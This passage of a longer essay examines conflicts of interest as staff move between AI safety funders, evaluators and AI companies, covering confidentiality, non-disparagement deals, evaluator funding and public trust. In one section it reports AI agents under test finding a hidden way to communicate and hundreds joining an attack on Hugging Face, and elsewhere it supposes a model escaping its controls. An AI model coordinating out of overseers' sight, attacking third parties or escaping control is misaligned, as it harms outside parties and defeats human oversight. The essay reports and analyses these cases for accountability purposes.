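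When a funder publishes less, its departing staff know more that outsiders don't. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy considered sharing what it was learning one of its core values. But it stopped writing about most grants in detail that year, so outsiders could read much less about what its staff concluded.

A funder could tell applicants how long its staff must keep applicants' information secret and whether staff may use it in a new job. When an employee starts talking to a company about a job, the funder could cut off their access to files on groups that test or criticise that company. If the employee joins the company, the funder could tell those groups so they can replace any test whose details the employee knew.

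### What company staff bring to a funder

Someone who has worked at an AI company knows how engineers train and test models and which safety problems keep coming up. They can use this general experience in any job. They may also know secrets, such as a planned product or an unpublished flaw in a model, which their contract probably forbids them to reveal.

General experience can improve grants without causing much trouble. Coefficient's wish list in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* includes projects to develop better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. A grantmaker who had helped write one would know which questions are hard in practice. Coefficient acknowledges this benefit in its conflict-of-interest summary, which says staff members' connections can give them "useful context and information".

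Secrets are much harder to use. Suppose a nonprofit asks for $800,000 to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. The grantmaker knows from her old job at an AI company that the company plans to release a similar tool for free in the spring. If she says nothing, the funder may waste the money. If she recommends against the grant and gives a vague reason, her managers can't check it and the applicant can't answer it. The company may also have cancelled the tool since she left.

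She should probably stand aside and suggest that the nonprofit ask several companies whether they are building anything similar. The companies might refuse to answer, but she would not have to break a promise or mislead anyone.

It would be worse if she knew that the company had run an important safety test badly. She couldn't warn donors or tell the groups that might investigate. She might be able to recommend more money for independent tests of that kind, which could do some good without revealing the secret. But her colleagues would approve grants without knowing the main reason for them, and outsiders could mistake her sudden interest in the company's tests for a grudge.

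Coefficient bars its staff from trading on important non-public information, but its published summary has no similar rule about using such information to choose grants. A board seat like the one Karnofsky held at OpenAI can raise the same problem, because it also gives access to company plans.

No public account of these moves shows a former company employee misusing company secrets at a funder. Most of the benefit of hiring such people probably comes from their general experience. A funder can therefore tell new staff not to share their old employer's secrets and still keep most of that benefit, though it will sometimes make a worse grant as a result.

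### Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic

People who join a company also have to settle what they can say in public. Carlsmith was used to publishing his views on AI, and he spent some time before starting at Anthropic agreeing what he could write. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there, such as his work on Claude's guiding document. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI.

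The terms are generous for an employee, but Anthropic keeps control over what he publishes on the subject where he has the most inside knowledge. If he came to think that Claude's guiding document had a serious flaw, he would need the company's approval to publish an essay about it.

Carlsmith expects other pressures too. Colleagues can discourage criticism informally, and telling the communications staff about a planned essay could have a similar effect, even though they can't veto it. He also wrote that people may receive and scrutinise his views differently because he works for an AI company, which could discourage him from speaking at all. He has access to confidential information, though he didn't expect this to affect his writing on broader questions much. He may also be too busy to write. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing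 he wanted.

Carlsmith published many of his views before he joined, so outsiders can more easily see whether they change. Karnofsky's critics have used his earlier writing in this way. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person called his comments on Anthropic's commitments "consistent across time", and another disputed this by citing a report he had written on such commitments. People outside a funder can't check a grantmaker in this way if the grantmaker's opinions are all in internal files.

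### Promises not to criticise a former employer

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise someone, and it can cover opinions based entirely on public information. From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign one, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post. The promise lasted for life, and people who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. In later years, OpenAI threatened to take back shares already earned by staff who refused to sign. These shares were often worth millions of dollars, and some people had only a week to decide, Gizmodo reported.

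The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. His signature was reportedly on some of the documents that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. That is hard to reconcile with his account, although he may have signed them without noticing the provision.

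OpenAI then released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticize the company. Some emails cancelled the ban, while others said only that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. Because the original agreement was secret, one former employee still felt unable to mention being released and had to ask OpenAI for permission.

The forum post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who later assessed AI companies for governments and nonprofits. Several people on the original list replied that they had never signed. Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, confirmed that he hadn't either.

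Terms like these would be a particular problem for a former employee who advises donors. OpenAI's agreement covered damaging statements "to any third party" made in a way calculated to harm its reputation. An adviser might have worried that even a private warning to a donor would count. The adviser also couldn't mention having promised not to make such statements, so a donor who heard no warning could assume there was nothing to warn about.

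According to the post, the terms might also have forbidden any action that made OpenAI less valuable, which could have included recommending grants to its critics. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the post's reading of one provision was too broad, and that the provision was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. Another commenter argued that people in AI policy already avoid attacking companies in public so as not to seem partisan. That is less true of donor advisers, whose clients expect frank opinions in private.

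Anthropic used narrower terms. It said it routinely included non-disparagement promises in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but never tied them to shares that staff had already earned. At least some former staff also had to keep the promise secret. Anthropic began removing the terms in June 2024. It later told signatories that they could disclose the promises and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Carlsmith wrote that the secret agreements were bad, and that a public comment about them by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had suggested a misleading picture, which McCandlish later clarified.

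The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered a non-disparagement clause must also be free to disclose that it exists. The policy could still allow a clause that stops a former employee who now advises donors from criticising Anthropic's business conduct or its treatment of staff. Donors should therefore ask any adviser who has worked at an AI company whether they have signed a non-disparagement clause.

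### Confidentiality after the promises are gone

Former staff who are free to criticise a company may still have to keep its secrets. One person who signed OpenAI's agreement, evidently METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes, wrote under the forum post that confidentiality was among the biggest obstacles to safety criticism. Confidentiality rules out any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, whereas a non-disparagement promise matters only for criticism based on public information.

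She also described informal pressures, such as a company becoming less keen to work with a critic on research or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. She wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but that signing probably had to some extent, because she wanted companies to trust her with confidential information. A grantmaker whose grantees need access to a company's models could feel the same pressure.

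OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 showed that staff and employers can disagree about what confidentiality allows, even when staff talk to an outside evaluator. OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential material, and they disputed its account (Riley 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how they had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

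Barnes wanted companies to protect employees who report safety concerns, even when their reports disclose confidential information. She also liked the idea of companies letting staff anonymously add corrections to designated public promises. For example, if a company promised to pause development at a certain point, an employee who knew it had no plans to pause could say so next to the promise. Funders would then learn about the problem at the same time as everyone else, without a grantmaker having to reveal confidential information from a previous job.

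A funder could be more open about secrets it can't publish by adapting Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers. These reviewers see parts of Anthropic's risk reports that the public doesn't. They can't reveal confidential details, but Anthropic asks them to state publicly what kind of information is missing, whether they agree with the reasons for withholding it, and whether it matters to any of their substantive disagreements with the report. A funder could note that confidential information had influenced a grant, and have someone with no ties to the company check whether the grant would still make sense without it.

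## Do the moves cost philanthropy public trust?

Outsiders rarely see how a funder handles a conflict of interest, so they judge its independence by public facts such as who pays whom, who is married to whom, and who used to work where. A funder can therefore lose their trust without making a biased grant. *Fortune*'s report on Karnofsky's hire was an early sign that the press found such ties newsworthy. In 2026, a conservative news outlet, a technology site, a social media critic and an academic wrote about similar ties. Most of the ties they described are real, but the four had much less evidence of the ties' effects.

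### The Washington Examiner on Biden's AI advisers

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns two officials, Jason Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan. Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

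According to the Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time the two men joined the government. Buchanan helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

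The details weaken the suggestion that a donor was buying policy for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy started funding CSET about two years before Anthropic existed. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donors were not paying for his White House work. Limits on chip sales to China also help every American company with Chinese competitors. The article also describes the policy imprecisely. The rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025 covered exports to most of the world and was separate from the controls on China that began in 2022.

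The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET don't mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts. The Examiner also asked Matheny, who now runs the RAND Corporation, for comment, but its article doesn't include any from him.

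Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made a broader accusation in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote of "reasonable concerns" that such recruits were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and named Moskovitz.

Suspicion can extend to people who, like Matheny and Buchanan, did not move between a safety funder and an AI company. Their only link to Anthropic was an investment in the company by the main donor to their former employer's funder.

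### Redwood Research and the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them found an unintended way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

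The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* highlighted Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving. It argued that independent scrutiny "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", since much of the next wave of donations will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those shares fell, there could be less money for checking AI systems when it was most needed.

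The grant is real, but the headline exaggerates Redwood's role. Greenblatt was one of three investigators and worked under contract to METR, which published the report. The claim about valuations is a forecast, since the article acknowledges that most of Coefficient's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune. The article also states that Berger "did not dispute the shape of that arrangement" in his interview with Smith. In the published interview, Smith asked whether groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said they clearly would not. Smith didn't ask whether the grant made Redwood less independent.

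The Next Web missed a closer staff tie. Cotra, who had led Coefficient's technical AI safety grantmaking, was investigating OpenAI alongside a researcher from one of Coefficient's largest grantees. It isn't obvious which way this would bias her. Moskovitz and Tuna's known stake was in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so a suspicious reader might expect the investigators to be too hard on OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that they were.

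The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), described a different pressure in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They disclosed that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had included more than 100. They also knew that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their findings.

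A commenter on the report's forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds the same problem across the field, where companies control the terms whether they invite evaluators in or pay them. Changing who funds Redwood would not solve that problem.

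In defence of this work, Berger told Smith that building guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy because governments won't move as fast, and that with companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". This is a good argument for philanthropic funding over company funding, but it gets weaker as more of the philanthropists' money comes from AI shares. Berger also suggested that regulators could later hire people from the groups philanthropy supports. This would give regulators more expertise, but critics such as Cruz already object to this route into government.

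Coefficient had acknowledged its dominance before these articles appeared. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published in October 2025 under the organization's old name, appealed for other donors. Transformer reported that the appeal conceded that the organization held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked others to "correct our blind spots". More donors would make grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But if most of the new donors worked at Anthropic, the appeal would do little to reassure people who worry about Anthropic's influence. It would also do little to correct blind spots if the new donors let Coefficient choose their grants.

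### The "Anthropic Network"

In a September 2026 post, Bass called on Congress to investigate what he named the "Anthropic Network", a group of funders, evaluators and journalists who, he argued, all depend on Anthropic's success. In the same post, he wrongly said METR was on Anthropic's payroll.

Bass also said the network was funded overwhelmingly by Good Ventures. METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. The list is incomplete, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately sought other donors.

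Bass is right that some of the same funders support evaluators and journalists. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, has given to the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, and METR receives money from Longview's pooled funds. A shared donor doesn't show that the two organisations coordinate their work, or that either follows Anthropic's wishes.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. This is some evidence against Bass's view of METR's motives, which implies that METR would go easy on Anthropic. But criticising an argument does a company less harm than declaring its model dangerous.

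*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more careful case by mapping the ties that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have to AI companies and donors. The forum is a group of twelve organisations that wants companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and director of the AI programme at Longview, a safety funder.

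Bak-Coleman objects to the whole arrangement and doesn't accuse individuals of bias. He considers evaluators independent only if a reasonable outsider would see them as free from undue influence. He supports this with a test from METR's own policy, which is whether publishing the full details of a conflict would make a reasonable person trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote the test for staff working on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the funding and careers of an entire field. It is fair to apply the test to a field, but very few people with the necessary expertise could pass it.

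In the discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one commenter responded to similar criticism by saying that expertise is rare and that "guilt-by-association" is not very fruitful. The commenter thought critics should point to specific bad decisions, or to evaluators' fear of losing access to models if they speak out. This defends individuals well, but it doesn't address Bak-Coleman's worry about what the public will believe.

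Funding for outside testing of AI models is concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish about new models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among the funders of the rest. These sources are too varied to be one Anthropic network, but doubts about a few of them could affect much of the outside testing.

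### Do funding labels change what people believe?

Medicine has better evidence on this than AI does, because drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of trials for three invented drugs. They randomly varied the quality of each trial and what the summary disclosed about its funding.

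The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But when a summary disclosed industry funding, they rated the methods lower and were less willing to believe the results or act on them. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality studies by similar amounts.

That can harm patients, because a doctor who dismisses a large, careful trial may not prescribe a drug that works. The researchers argued that a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sided with the doctors. The doctors had some reason for caution, since industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials.

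Two later experiments in Europe found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials (*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, 2014). Some summaries left out the funding, some named the funder, and some also listed the authors' financial ties. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed by at most 0.6 points between the groups, and no difference was statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a smaller one.

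*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a fictional antipsychotic drug trial. They rated it 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a drug company had funded the trial and 4.76 when it mentioned no such funding. Yet they rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at an average of 8 out of 10.

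One possible explanation is that the 269 American doctors knew they were in a study about funding disclosure, while the French and Dutch doctors did not. People may discount industry-funded work mainly when something makes them think about the funding. If so, a note about donors at the back of an evaluator's report might do little damage to trust, but a headline about the same donors could do a lot. None of these experiments tested news coverage or AI evaluators, and a drug company paying for its own trial is a much more direct tie than Coefficient's grant to Redwood.

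The Dutch psychiatrists also rated the trial more credible when the new drug did no better than an existing one (5.10) than when it did better (4.29). AI evaluators might likewise gain more trust by publishing results that companies dislike than by changing their donors.

Suppose METR correctly warned that a new OpenAI model could escape its controls. A legislator who believed Bass might dismiss the warning as an attempt to help Anthropic, even though the model could still escape. Such distrust also wouldn't help anyone spot a poor evaluation by a group whose donors nobody had investigated.

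### What surveys show

Americans want someone other than the companies to check AI. In 2025, Gallup found that 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which supports campaigns for limits on AI, asked in a survey who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develop. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Evaluators could therefore lose much of their public support if people stop seeing them as independent.

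But a low trust score for a safety funder would not show that staff moves had caused it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that, on AI, Americans were more likely to distrust than trust every group in the survey except themselves, their family and their friends. The distrusted groups included news organisations and AI companies.

No survey appears to have asked whether people trust Coefficient, METR or Redwood, or whether a grantmaker's move to Anthropic would affect that trust, so claims that the moves have damaged public trust are still opinion. Most people have probably never heard of these organisations. Researchers could test the effect by showing people the same safety report and varying only what it discloses about the authors' former employers and funders.

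### Has anyone acted on these doubts?

The US government seems to have removed an official over a tie to an AI company. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job running the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026 after four days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

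The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the decision may have had little to do with independence. Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, advises the same centre. Burns's tie was also to a company, not a philanthropic funder.

Legislators still want outside reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will require large AI developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. This gives the auditor a more direct financial tie to the developer than any tie that runs through Coefficient. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the commentator Anton Leicht predicted that evaluations will lose support as policy tools if they look like part of the companies' publicity. He was more worried about evaluators being close to the companies than about who pays them.

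Journalists disagree on how to describe these groups. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called METR and Redwood "independent testing organizations" a few days before The Next Web questioned Redwood's funding. Transformer discloses its donors when it writes about them, and added a disclosure about Longview to one article after publication.

Some grantees have changed their practices. METR, for example, tightened its rules on donations from AI companies and their staff. But no grantee appears to have publicly refused Coefficient's money, or dropped a partner, because a grantmaker went to work for an AI company.

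Epoch AI accepted $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, the month after Bass and The Next Web published their criticisms. Its staff may think the money doesn't harm their reputation, or they may have had nowhere else to get that much.
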